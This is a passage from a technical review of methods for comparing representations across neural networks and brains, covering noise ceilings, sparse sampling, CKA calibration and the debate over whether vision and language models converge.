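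3. Run the code on known cases. A rotated copy of a network should score 1 on a measure that ignores rotation, and independent random data should score close to the expected baseline.
4. Remove the inputs with the most extreme activations and recompute the score. If it changes a lot, it describes those inputs more than the rest.
5. Shuffle the inputs and repeat the whole analysis, including any search for the best layers. If the calibrated score is near zero, there is little agreement to explain.
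6. If the claim is about more than categories or other groups, shuffle within the groups as well.
7. Compare the result with two reference points: the score for untrained networks given the same inputs, and the score for two seeds of the same network. A cross-model score of 0.6 is impressive if these are 0.1 and 0.65, and unimpressive if they are 0.55 and 0.95.
8. List the cues that could produce the agreement, such as brightness, sentence length or background. Remove each one or vary it independently of the property of interest, then recompute the score.
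9. Repeat the comparison on a different kind of dataset and with a measure that weights the activations differently, such as mKNN after CKA. Report any disagreement, since it often shows which part of the representation the systems share.
10. If the claim is that two systems use the same information, and not only that they arrange inputs similarly, test it with an intervention or with inputs designed to make them disagree.

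## Differences between neural recordings and network activations

Most of these checks assume that a response matrix holds every unit's exact response. That is true of a network layer, but a brain recording holds noisy readings from a tiny sample of neurons, or from voxels that each combine signals from many neurons. These differences often bias a score in a predictable direction, so researchers can correct for some of them.

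### Correcting a correlation for noise

Suppose a neuron's recorded response to each photograph is $x = s + e$. The part $s$ recurs whenever the same photograph appears, and $e$ is noise unrelated to $s$ or to the photograph. The neuron's reliability $\rho$ is the share of its variance that recurs, $\mathrm{var}(s)/\mathrm{var}(x)$. Noise doesn't change the covariance between the recording and a model's prediction $m$, but it does increase the variance of $x$. Therefore

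$$\mathrm{corr}(m,x)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(m,s)}{\mathrm{sd}(m)\,\mathrm{sd}(x)}=\mathrm{corr}(m,s)\,\sqrt{\rho}.$$

With a true correlation of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.57. Even a perfect model would score only $\sqrt{0.5}=0.71$, which is the noise ceiling. Dividing 0.57 by this ceiling recovers the true correlation of 0.8. Dividing by the reliability itself is an easy mistake and would give 1.13, which is impossible for a correlation. When we compare two brains, both recordings are noisy and the factor becomes $\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$, so if both reliabilities are 0.5, the same true correlation appears as 0.40.

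Researchers estimate reliability by showing the same photographs repeatedly. The correlation between two single repeats is $\rho$, and averaging $n$ repeats raises the reliability to

$$\rho_n=\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which is known as the Spearman-Brown formula. It matters in practice because a common method is to split the repeats in half and correlate the two averages. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes this step in Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings. The result is the reliability of half the data. If the halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability of all the data is 0.67. Using 0.5 would put the ceiling at 0.71 instead of 0.82 and make the corrected score 15% too high.

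In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, Cadena, Willeke and colleagues (2024) recorded 458 neurons in primary visual cortex (V1) and 255 in V4, an area further along the visual pathway. On average, the image accounted for only about 31% of the variance in a V1 neuron's spike counts and 32% in a V4 neuron's. They excluded the neurons below 15% (116 in V1 and 53 in V4). A cutoff like this is necessary because dividing by a ceiling near zero can produce almost any score, but it also means that the results describe only the more reliable neurons.

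They showed each of their 75 test images 40 to 55 times. By the formula above, averaging 50 repeats raises a reliability of 0.32 to 0.96, so noise in the test data hardly mattered. Their best networks predicted the averaged responses with a correlation of 0.69 in V1 but only 0.41 in V4. They accounted for about 50% of the explainable variance in V1 and 12.5% in V4. The V4 neurons were no noisier than the V1 neurons, so noise does not explain the gap.

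A ceiling also doesn't correct for noise in the data used to fit the map. Cadena and colleagues showed most of their roughly 10,000 training images only once. A map fitted to these noisy responses will usually predict less well than one fitted to clean responses, even if the network has exactly the right features.

### Noise ceilings for dissimilarity matrices

In RSA, the ceiling applies to a whole dissimilarity matrix and is usually estimated from several people's data. Nili and colleagues define it as the average correlation between the true model's matrix and each person's matrix. Nobody knows the true model, so they estimate a lower and an upper bound.

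The upper bound comes from correlating each person's matrix with the average of everyone's matrices, whose entries are standardised or ranked before averaging. No model could do better, but the bound is too high because the average includes each person's own noise. The lower bound comes from correlating each person's matrix with the average of the others. It is too low because an average over a few people is noisy.

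If half the variance in each person's matrix is shared by everyone and the other half is independent, the true model would score 0.71. The bounds would be 0.61 and 0.79 with four people, and 0.69 and 0.72 with 20.

A model below the ceiling's lower bound has room for improvement. If a model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1, Nili and colleagues recommend improving the experiment. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that researchers cannot reject a model that is not significantly below the ceiling, though more data might reveal its faults. The ceiling also counts differences between people as unexplainable, so a model could reach it and still miss something real about every individual.

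### Distances that noise inflates

Noise makes recorded responses look further apart than they are. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the responses to photographs $i$ and $j$ across $d$ voxels, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared distance between the recorded responses is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2+2d\sigma^2$. If two photographs produce identical true responses in 90 voxels and the noise variance is 1, their recorded responses will have an average squared distance of 180.

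A cross-validated distance avoids this by multiplying the difference measured in one set of repeats by the difference measured in another:

$$\tilde d_{ij}^{\,2}=\big(x_i^{(1)}-x_j^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(x_i^{(2)}-x_j^{(2)}\big).$$

The noise in the two sets is independent, so its products average to zero and the expected value is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. The estimate can be negative when two responses are nearly the same, which allows it to average zero when the true distance is zero. Nili and colleagues' version, the linear-discriminant $t$ value, finds the weighted sum of voxels that best separates two stimuli in one half of the data, then computes how reliably that sum separates them in the other half.

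If the noise is the same for every photograph, it adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves RSA's ranking of expected distances unchanged. If the noise varies because some photographs were shown fewer times, those photographs will seem far from all the others. When two people see the photographs on the same schedule, both of their matrices will show this pattern, and RSA could then find agreement even if their brains represent the photographs in unrelated ways.

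Distances between network activations contain no measurement noise, which gives networks an advantage over brain recordings when both are used to explain a third system. Nili and colleagues warn against formally comparing a noiseless model with noisy recordings in this way. A network could match human cortex better than a monkey's recordings do only because the monkey's recordings are noisy.

### Recording a few hundred neurons

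*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites an estimate of 35 million neurons in primate V1, while recordings of single neurons usually cover a few hundred across several visual areas. By the paper's rough calculation, the same coverage of a network layer would be 1 to 200 units.

Too few neurons make CKA too low, even in its debiased form. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* shows that the expected score is approximately

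$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\Big(1+\dfrac{\gamma_a-1}{Q_a}\Big)\Big(1+\dfrac{\gamma_b-1}{Q_b}\Big)}},$$

where $Q$ is the number of recorded neurons and $\gamma$ is the effective number of dimensions, the same quantity that replaced the layer's width in the earlier baseline for CKA. Suppose two brain areas have identical geometry with 101 effective dimensions, and we record 100 neurons from each. Their expected score is 0.5 instead of 1. If one of them is a network layer that we can read whole, only one of the factors applies and the score is 0.71.

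The error comes from the denominator, which compares each sample of neurons with itself. This pairs every neuron with itself, and these perfect matches make the sample look more self-similar than the full population. The correction drops the terms for these pairs, just as debiased CKA drops the similarity of each input to itself. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes the problem in terms of the sample's principal directions, which differ more from those of the full population as the sample shrinks.

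Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA gives zero for unrelated data, whatever the number of units. Sparse sampling multiplies the true score by a factor below 1, but their test couldn't reveal this because the true score for unrelated data is already zero.

In Sparsely Sampled Inputs, Chun, Canatar and colleagues tested their correction on recordings from two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes each across V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT). They split one area's electrodes into two groups, which should have a CKA of 1. The usual estimates were far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes. When they compared networks with the brain, the bias was small for V1 but large for V4 and IT, so the uncorrected scores also distorted comparisons between areas.

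With linear regression, the effect of recording fewer neurons depends on the direction of prediction. When researchers predict neural recordings from network activations, they fit each neuron separately, so having fewer neurons makes the average score less certain but doesn't systematically lower it. When they predict activations from recordings, the score falls because the missing neurons are missing predictors.

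Limited data also rules out some tests. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes training a reliable sparse autoencoder on voxels as impractical because there are too few responses. It applies autoencoders only to the networks and uses the resulting features to predict one person's voxels, which they predict better than the original units do.

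### Voxels and slow signals

Suppose one neuron responds to an image patch with $\max(u,0)$ and its neighbour with $\max(-u,0)$, where $u$ is positive for bright patches and negative for dark ones. Together they distinguish bright from dark. A voxel that averages them records $|u|/2$, which is the same for a bright patch and an equally dark one.

An fMRI voxel averages the activity of many neurons, so the signal that survives depends on how those neurons are laid out. The voxel keeps much of the shared signal if neurons with similar preferences sit together, but loses it if neurons with opposite preferences are evenly mixed. The neurons may therefore differ in their responses even when fMRI shows no difference. Averaging also mixes the responses of individual neurons, so matching network units to voxels can't show whether the network has the same single-neuron responses as the brain.

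Recordings of blood flow also blur timing. *Don't stop the training* (2022) compares a speech network with brain responses to sounds and averages the network's activations over each 10-second sound, because the recorded signal is too slow to follow changes in them. Averaging makes the activations and brain responses comparable, but two networks that produce the same activations in a different order within those 10 seconds would get the same score. Electrodes and MEG preserve timing better, although MEG loses much of the spatial detail.

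### Choices in reading a network

Even with a complete set of activations, researchers must decide which ones to compare. A language model produces a vector for every token, so a sentence has many possible representations. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token's vector depends only on that token, so it is the same for every sentence that begins with it. The last token's vector can contain information from the whole sentence, but the model also uses it to predict the next token. Averaging the vectors over tokens, called pooling, gives one vector per sentence but loses information about where in the sentence something occurred. Two models might appear similar under one rule and not under another, so researchers need to use the same rule for both and check whether the result depends on it.

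Image networks pose a similar problem because their units cover patches of different sizes. Cadena and colleagues tuned the input image size for each network. Otherwise, a layer might have predicted V4 best merely because its units covered patches about as large as those V4 neurons cover.

Then there is normalisation. Imagine two layers with 1,001 uncorrelated units each, where one unit has a variance of 100 and the others have a variance of 1. If the layers share only the large unit, their CKA with unlimited inputs is

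$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+1000}=0.91.$$

Rescaling every unit to equal variance first would lower the score to 0.001. The original score doesn't reveal that 1,000 units are unrelated, while the rescaled score gives the dominant unit no more weight than any other. Reporting both, along with the score after removing the largest unit, would show whether the agreement comes mainly from that unit. A large but constant coordinate can also make the cosine between any two activation vectors close to 1 unless it is subtracted. CKA avoids this because centring removes the coordinate.

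The result of a comparison also depends on whether researchers read a layer before or after its activation function. Networks A and B, from the first example, match perfectly after a rotation. Applying ReLU to A's responses gives (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), while applying it to B's gives (0.71, 0.71), (0, 0.71), (0, 0) and (0.71, 0). Inputs 3 and 4 now produce the same response in A but different responses in B, so no function of A's new responses can reproduce B's.

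Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, found a milder form of this effect in image networks trained from different seeds. The networks used softplus, a smooth function similar to ReLU that never reaches zero, so it can be inverted. Linear regression mapped one network's responses onto another's well at every layer before softplus. After softplus, the fit was only moderate in the intermediate layers, then improved again before the next softplus.

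Thobani and colleagues therefore invert the softplus, fit a linear map and apply the softplus again. This method predicted the other network's responses nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns. A researcher who used only ordinary regression on the activation function's outputs might have concluded that networks trained from different seeds had learned substantially different things. An approximate version of the method also improved predictions between mice, for which the researchers had recordings of individual neurons. It did not improve predictions between people in fMRI data, where voxel averaging may have hidden the effect.

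### When seeds can stand in for animals

Recorded animals differ in genes, experience and anatomy, whereas training runs of one network that differ only in random seed have far more in common. Models released by different companies may also share much of their training data, so counting ten of them as ten independent cases would overstate the evidence.

Comparing networks trained from different random seeds is the right way to test a claim about a training recipe, such as "this architecture and objective produce a representation like V4". The result should hold for most seeds, and the sample size is the number of networks, not the number of units. Agreement across seeds can't show that different kinds of system arrive at the same representation, because the shared data or architecture could explain the agreement. Testing that claim requires varying the data and architecture too. A claim about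 one particular released model doesn't require testing other seeds.

It is less clear whether networks trained from different seeds resemble individual animals. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that differences in initial weights and data order may be nothing like the real sources of variation between brains. Mehrer and colleagues varied the training images too, which imitates differences in experience, but animals also differ in their wiring and number of neurons.

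### Causal tests

Researchers can set any activation in a network to an exact value, leave everything else alone and rerun the same input. The patching and steering experiments described earlier depend on this. In a brain, they can stimulate or silence some cells, but rarely with that precision, and never across a whole area with every other cell held fixed.

Researchers can influence neurons indirectly by constructing images designed to drive them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that networks which predict visual neurons well vary dramatically in how well they can generate images to control those neurons. A model may predict responses to natural photographs from cues that usually appear alongside the features that drive the neuron. An image generated from the model can then exaggerate those cues without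 including the features themselves. Control is therefore a stronger test than prediction, although researchers are still intervening on the input and not on the representation.

### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Even with perfect recordings, a high score might not identify the right model of the brain. Han and colleagues found that very different architectures predicted real recordings from macaque visual cortex almost equally well. In inferior temporal cortex (IT), the standard deviation of the scores across models was 0.016.

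They then replaced the brain with a target network whose architecture they knew. They tested how well six candidates, including convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a transformer, predicted the responses of 3,000 of the target's units to 3,200 images. One candidate had the same architecture as the target, usually with a different random seed, and the data contained no noise. Even so, when they used linear regression, a candidate with the wrong architecture predicted best for several layers of three targets. For example, the recurrent network CORnet-S was the best predictor of some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain area might have concluded that the area was recurrent.

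Linear CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target layer, although some wrong ones scored nearly as high. Including all of the target's units widened the gap. Natural-looking images also separated the candidates better than textures and noise did, but there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of every other kind, so the number of images may partly explain the difference.

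The tests did worse when Han and colleagues asked a broader question. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three targets, leaving out each target's exact architecture. In many layers, the two families did not differ significantly on either measure. This is closer to neuroscience, where no candidate is likely to match the brain in every detail.

They also found that AlexNet predicted the brain about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. The brain is probably less similar to AlexNet than a second AlexNet is. The effect that Thobani and colleagues found may partly explain the result, since linear regression can underestimate the similarity between two networks trained from different seeds.

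*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a related problem in a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. An automated search produced the models that were most accurate on familiar kinds of test data, but they failed on new kinds of stimulus. The search recovered the mechanism when it was also given information about the circuit's structure. Maps of real neural connections could supply this information, which a prediction score alone does not contain.

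### What brain-prediction scores reward

*Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, an opinion piece, argues that neuroscientists now optimise regression scores instead of deciding what makes a model good. In its main example, the best-fitting models disagreed with known properties of the neural circuit. It attributes such failures to the biases of linear regression. For instance, a regression can fit neural data more easily from a layer whose activity varies along many directions, whether or not the brain uses those directions. *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (Malhotra and Bowers, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion after a controlled experiment on which visual features drive predictions of IT.

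*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows that the score depends only loosely on what a network does. It changes the weights of the vision transformer at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard while keeping the network's function fixed. The IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719. Part of that range comes from steering the network on the same images and recording sites used to score it, but the difference was still 0.039 on new images and sites. That is more than twice the standard deviation Han and colleagues found across architectures in IT, though the two studies used different sets of models.

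Better object recognition doesn't guarantee a better match to neural recordings either. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that, among 135 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to predict IT neurons less well. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports that networks' neural scores correlate only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with their behavioural similarity to people.

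The ranking also depends on the measure, as the modest correlations between regression, RSA and CKA scores in the previous section suggest. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision networks with one another. Procrustes distance clearly separated trained from untrained networks, while soft matching was better at separating convolutional networks from transformers. Linear regression did neither in the example they show. Procrustes distance and linear CKA tracked differences in the networks' behaviour most closely, while regression tracked them only modestly. They measured behaviour by training a new linear classifier on each network's activations, which may favour measures sensitive to high-variance directions.

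Defenders of brain-model comparison can point out that training improves the scores. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures with fMRI responses to 62 images and found that trained networks matched human IT better than untrained ones. Fitting the weights of each network's principal components improved the match further. Cadena and colleagues compared 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, and those trained to classify scenes or objects predicted V4 best. The choice of task mattered less in V1. Controlled comparisons like this are much better evidence about the training task than a leaderboard of unrelated models.

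### Other animals as the standard

A noise ceiling estimates how well any model could predict a recording. We can also ask whether a model resembles an animal as closely as another animal of the same species does. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* for extending Turing's test from behaviour to internal representations.

Chun and colleagues used corrected CKA to compare their two monkeys and found a similarity of about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. Two convolutional networks also matched IT less well than V1, but relative to the monkeys' similarity to each other, the networks were about equally close to all three areas. A low score in IT therefore does not necessarily mean that a network is a worse model of that area. However, this baseline comes from only one pair of monkeys. IT responses were also less consistent across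 repeats of the same image, so some of the drop in similarity between the monkeys may come from fluctuations within each monkey rather than differences between them.

A model can also correlate better with an animal's recordings than another animal does, without being more like an animal. In the earlier example of intersubject correlation, two people with loadings of 0.7 correlated at 0.49, but a noiseless model of the shared part would correlate at 0.7 with each. The model scores higher because it has no noise or individual quirks. A fair comparison needs to correct both sides for noise, and even then a model that captures only what everyone shares can score higher than any real individual.

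Thobani and colleagues use the comparison between animals to decide which maps to allow. They look for the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible, then use the same functions between a model and an animal. This replaces a general argument about rotations and linear maps with an empirical question. A good set should also keep different brain areas apart, which they measure with

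$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to other areas.

Strict measures can score poorly. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.9, the score is only 0.11. A more flexible map that lowers $a$ to 0.3 and $b$ to 0.6 scores 0.5, even though it makes different areas look more alike. Soft matching scored poorly in mice, in people and across network seeds because it matched even the same area poorly between individuals. Linear regression did better, and accounting for the activation function helped further in mice and networks. Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and the ability to identify an area need not conflict. But they tried only a handful of map types, and separating V1 from V4 is easier than separating two plausible models of V4.

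Their method also requires the map to work in both directions. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* likewise warns that prediction scores are asymmetric, as with networks H and J earlier. Mapping the brain to the model penalises the model for features the brain lacks.

The direction of prediction mattered for a network trained so that nearby units respond similarly, as they do in visual cortex. Predicting human fMRI responses from the network barely distinguished it from networks without this constraint, but predicting the network's activity from the brain strongly favoured it. However, the constraint may also simplify the network's activity, which would make it easier to predict from any recording that contains the relevant signal. Thobani and colleagues themselves note that recording only some of the neurons may affect the brain-to-model direction. A network feature that the brain seems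 to lack could have a counterpart among the unrecorded neurons.

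## The dispute over whether large models converge

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether large models trained on different kinds of data are coming to represent the world in the same way. Much of the disagreement is about which test to use, because the researchers have mostly studied the same 1,024 captioned images and many of the same models.

### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* treats an image and its caption as two views of the same event. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text will converge on the same statistical model of those events as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only shadows and take them for reality.

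Part of the argument concerns an idealised contrastive learner, a model that learns to give two observations a high similarity if they tend to occur together. Up to a constant, it would set the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ to their pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ each make up 10% of observations, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they occur together 5% of the time, the PMI is $\log 5$, or about 1.6.

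Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one caption, and no two events produce the same image or the same caption. The images of two events then occur together exactly as often as their captions do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the table of PMI values is identical for images and text because of this assumption. An ideal image model and an ideal text model would therefore agree on every distance between inputs.

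Real models fall short of this ideal, so supporters of the hypothesis must also explain why models would approach it. Huh and colleagues argued that larger models perform more tasks, and that their sets of tasks should increasingly overlap. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that Huh and colleagues did not test this argument.

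The main evidence for convergence is that more capable language models had more neighbours in common with vision models in a study by Huh and colleagues. They gave the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. For each pair of models, they computed mKNN with $k=10$ at every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

The overlap itself was small, at 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. This means that an image and its caption share, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of a neighbour for unrelated models. The two models' representations are clearly related but far from the same, so the hypothesis depends on how the trend continues.

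### Calibration and the Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gives 204 pairs. They checked how closely each score followed the language models' ability, before and after the shuffling calibration described earlier:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
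| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend weakened sharply for measures that use all the distances, but not for mKNN. To test whether short distances at least match across models, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs as similar. This version showed no alignment after calibration. The models increasingly matched in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are.

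They therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They call it a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that converged on the same overall geometry would also converge on the same neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, so the result is better described as weak evidence for global convergence than as evidence against it.

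### Larger comparison sets

With only 1,024 inputs to search, two models may find the same neighbour because the set contains nothing closer for either. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. Given a photograph of a car and a million alternatives, a vision model might reasonably find another car in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably find a caption about the same make of car in any pose, so their neighbours would differ.

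As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at $k=1$. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the drop.

The cross-modal overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1% of the collection. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%, so it was equally coarse. In a collection of a million, the nearest 1% is 10,000 images, enough to hold a broad category such as vehicles. With a million images, the trend with language ability vanished at $k=10$ and returned at $k=10{,}000$. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

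An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection of 15 million images. (The paper gives a factor of about 800, which would be right for a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of around 1% is not convergence. This is a good answer to the claim that the models have nearly converged, but it doesn't rule out a small amount of shared fine structure.

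Koepke and colleagues also looked for the source of the disagreement. They tested whether short captions were the problem, using ImageNet photographs and captions of different lengths written by Google's Gemini model. Agreement improved with caption length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, vision–language pairs reached 83% to 92% of the agreement between vision models on CKA, but only 51% to 58% on RSA. Three directions account for 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only those three directions, and fell to 0.55 when they restored the rest.

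They take this to mean that the two kinds of model arrange fine detail differently, mostly within categories. The claim about categories doesn't fit neatly with their own numbers. Within categories, vision–language agreement was 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models, a higher share than for the images as a whole. The model that writes the longer captions may also leave out the same visual details that the short ones lack.

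The trend in the original experiment may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including ones stronger than any in the 2024 study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing the newer models' average. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued. The vision models in this check were all versions of DINOv2, so DINOv2 itself could be limiting the overlap.

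The second concerns the assumption that each image has one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, or more images for each caption, mKNN fell even though the models had not changed. They treat this as a fault in the test rather than as evidence about the models.

### Comparing links instead of distances

Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. Unlike CKA, mKNN is local, and it also ignores the size of the distances. Junwon You and colleagues point this out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* and add the missing combination, a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs:

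1. List all pairs of inputs from closest to farthest.
2. Go down the list and link each pair, unless existing links already connect the two inputs.
3. Stop when everything is connected, which always takes $n-1$ links.

If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the two models' sets of links, the score is the fraction that they have in common:

$$\frac{\lvert T_X\cap T_Y\rvert}{n-1}.$$

For unrelated models, the expected score is $2/n$, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

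The two networks described earlier place two dogs, two cars and two boats along a line, with the cars and boats swapped in the second. Each network's tree has five links. The three that join the two dogs, the two cars and the two boats are the same in both trees. The two longer links differ, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

All 204 model pairs scored above chance after calibration, and the score generally rose with model size. Its correlation with mKNN across pairs was 0.968. Junwon You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are linked, both in local neighbourhoods and in the global structure.

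They then required the links to have similar lengths. A link that both models share counts in full only if its length $d$, relative to the model's other distances, is the same in both. Otherwise it receives the weight

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\log d_X-\log d_Y\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 when $\tau=1$, 0.39 when $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero when $\tau=0.01$.

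| Strictness | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this drop is inevitable, because a smaller $\tau$ lowers the weight of any mismatch. Applying the formula to the first two rows suggests that shared links typically differ in length by roughly 10% to 20%. Distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to be similar anyway, so this closeness may mean little. More telling, the trend with model size flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. The same happened with video and text.

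### The lattice hypothesis

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies conflict because their tests differ in strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The strongest test requires every distance to be the same in both models, as it would be for the ideal learners in the Platonic argument. The next requires the distances to be equal after rescaling, which gives a CKA of 1. The third requires the models to agree on the order of all distances from shortest to longest.

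Below that, the tests split into two branches, one comparing nearest neighbours and the other comparing spanning trees. The order of the distances determines both, but neither determines the other, so two models can pass a neighbour test and fail a tree test, or the reverse.

The Lattice Representation Hypothesis has two parts. The first describes what two models share by the set of tests they pass, which is more a way to organise results than a prediction. The second holds that choices such as the training procedure and the objective determine which tests separately trained models pass reliably. Shi and colleagues also checked the main finding of each earlier critique.

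**Calibration.** CKA has a higher chance level in some layers than in others. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all layers, the threshold follows the highest chance level at any pair of layers, which need not be the pair with the highest score. Here is an invented example for two sizes of language model:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA at any pair of layers | 0.40 | 0.45 |
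| Chance level at that pair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Highest chance level at any pair | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Calibrated score | 0.33 | 0.27 |

At their best layers, the larger model matches the vision model more closely than the smaller one does, and the two have the same chance level. The larger model's calibrated score is still lower because another of its layers has a high chance level. This can't happen with mKNN, whose chance level is the same for every layer.

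Shi and colleagues found the predicted pattern in four families of language model. In three of them, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the highest chance level, and the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the language model, calibration never reversed the trend.

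So global agreement may still be growing even when calibration removes a CKA trend. But this doesn't fully explain the LLaMA-1 results. Shi and colleagues also calibrated each pair of LLaMA-1 layers separately before taking the maximum. They expected the trend to survive, but it reversed again, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any of their trends to be statistically significant.

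A spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because the input has no other links when the procedure reaches that one, so nothing can rule it out. On 2,047 image–caption pairs, about 88% of the links that a vision model's tree and a language model's tree had in common were nearest-neighbour links. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures nearest-neighbour overlap, which explains why it followed mKNN so closely.

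The remaining links join separate clusters, so they are the links that test global structure. They make up about 15% of each tree and 12% of the shared links, which makes them roughly three-quarters as likely to be shared as nearest-neighbour links. This gives some support to Junwon You and colleagues, since none of these links matched in the example with cars and boats. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size, as it must if models are converging.

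**Larger collections.** When $k$ is fixed, enlarging the collection means comparing the models at a finer scale. Shi and colleagues think this explains at least part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found. Koepke and colleagues say much the same, so the two papers differ less on this point than the framing suggests. The new measurements also support the original contrast. Each time the collection doubled, overlap at $k=10$ fell by about a third for vision–language pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for language models that differed only in seed.

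Shi and colleagues also tested whether a strong form of convergence could hold despite low CKA. Two models could agree on the order of all distances but scale them differently, for example by compressing long distances. Neighbours would then match exactly while CKA was low. The researchers predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. The curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the difference, so most of what the straight line left unexplained was disagreement about which distances are longer.

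### Where the critiques agree and conflict

All four critiques accept that vision and language models agree far more than by chance, and none finds close agreement on exact distances. They also reproduce the original trend at its original scale: better or larger language models agree more with vision models on which 1% of inputs are nearest to a given input.

Gröger and colleagues call this agreement local, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse. Both descriptions can be right, because the nearest 1% is a small part of the collection but can still span a broad category. The results conflict only if "local" means that the models agree on an input's closest matches in a large collection. Koepke and colleagues have much stronger evidence on that question, because Gröger and colleagues tested only small collections.

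The status of global convergence is a real disagreement:

| Claim about global structure | Evidence for it | Why it remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Overall geometry does not converge | The CKA trend weakens after calibration | Calibrating the best layers can remove a trend by itself |
| Links between inputs converge globally | Spanning-tree overlap rises with model size | Most shared links join nearest neighbours |
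| Vision and language keep different geometries | RSA stays well below the level for two vision models | This describes current models and captions, not where a trend leads |

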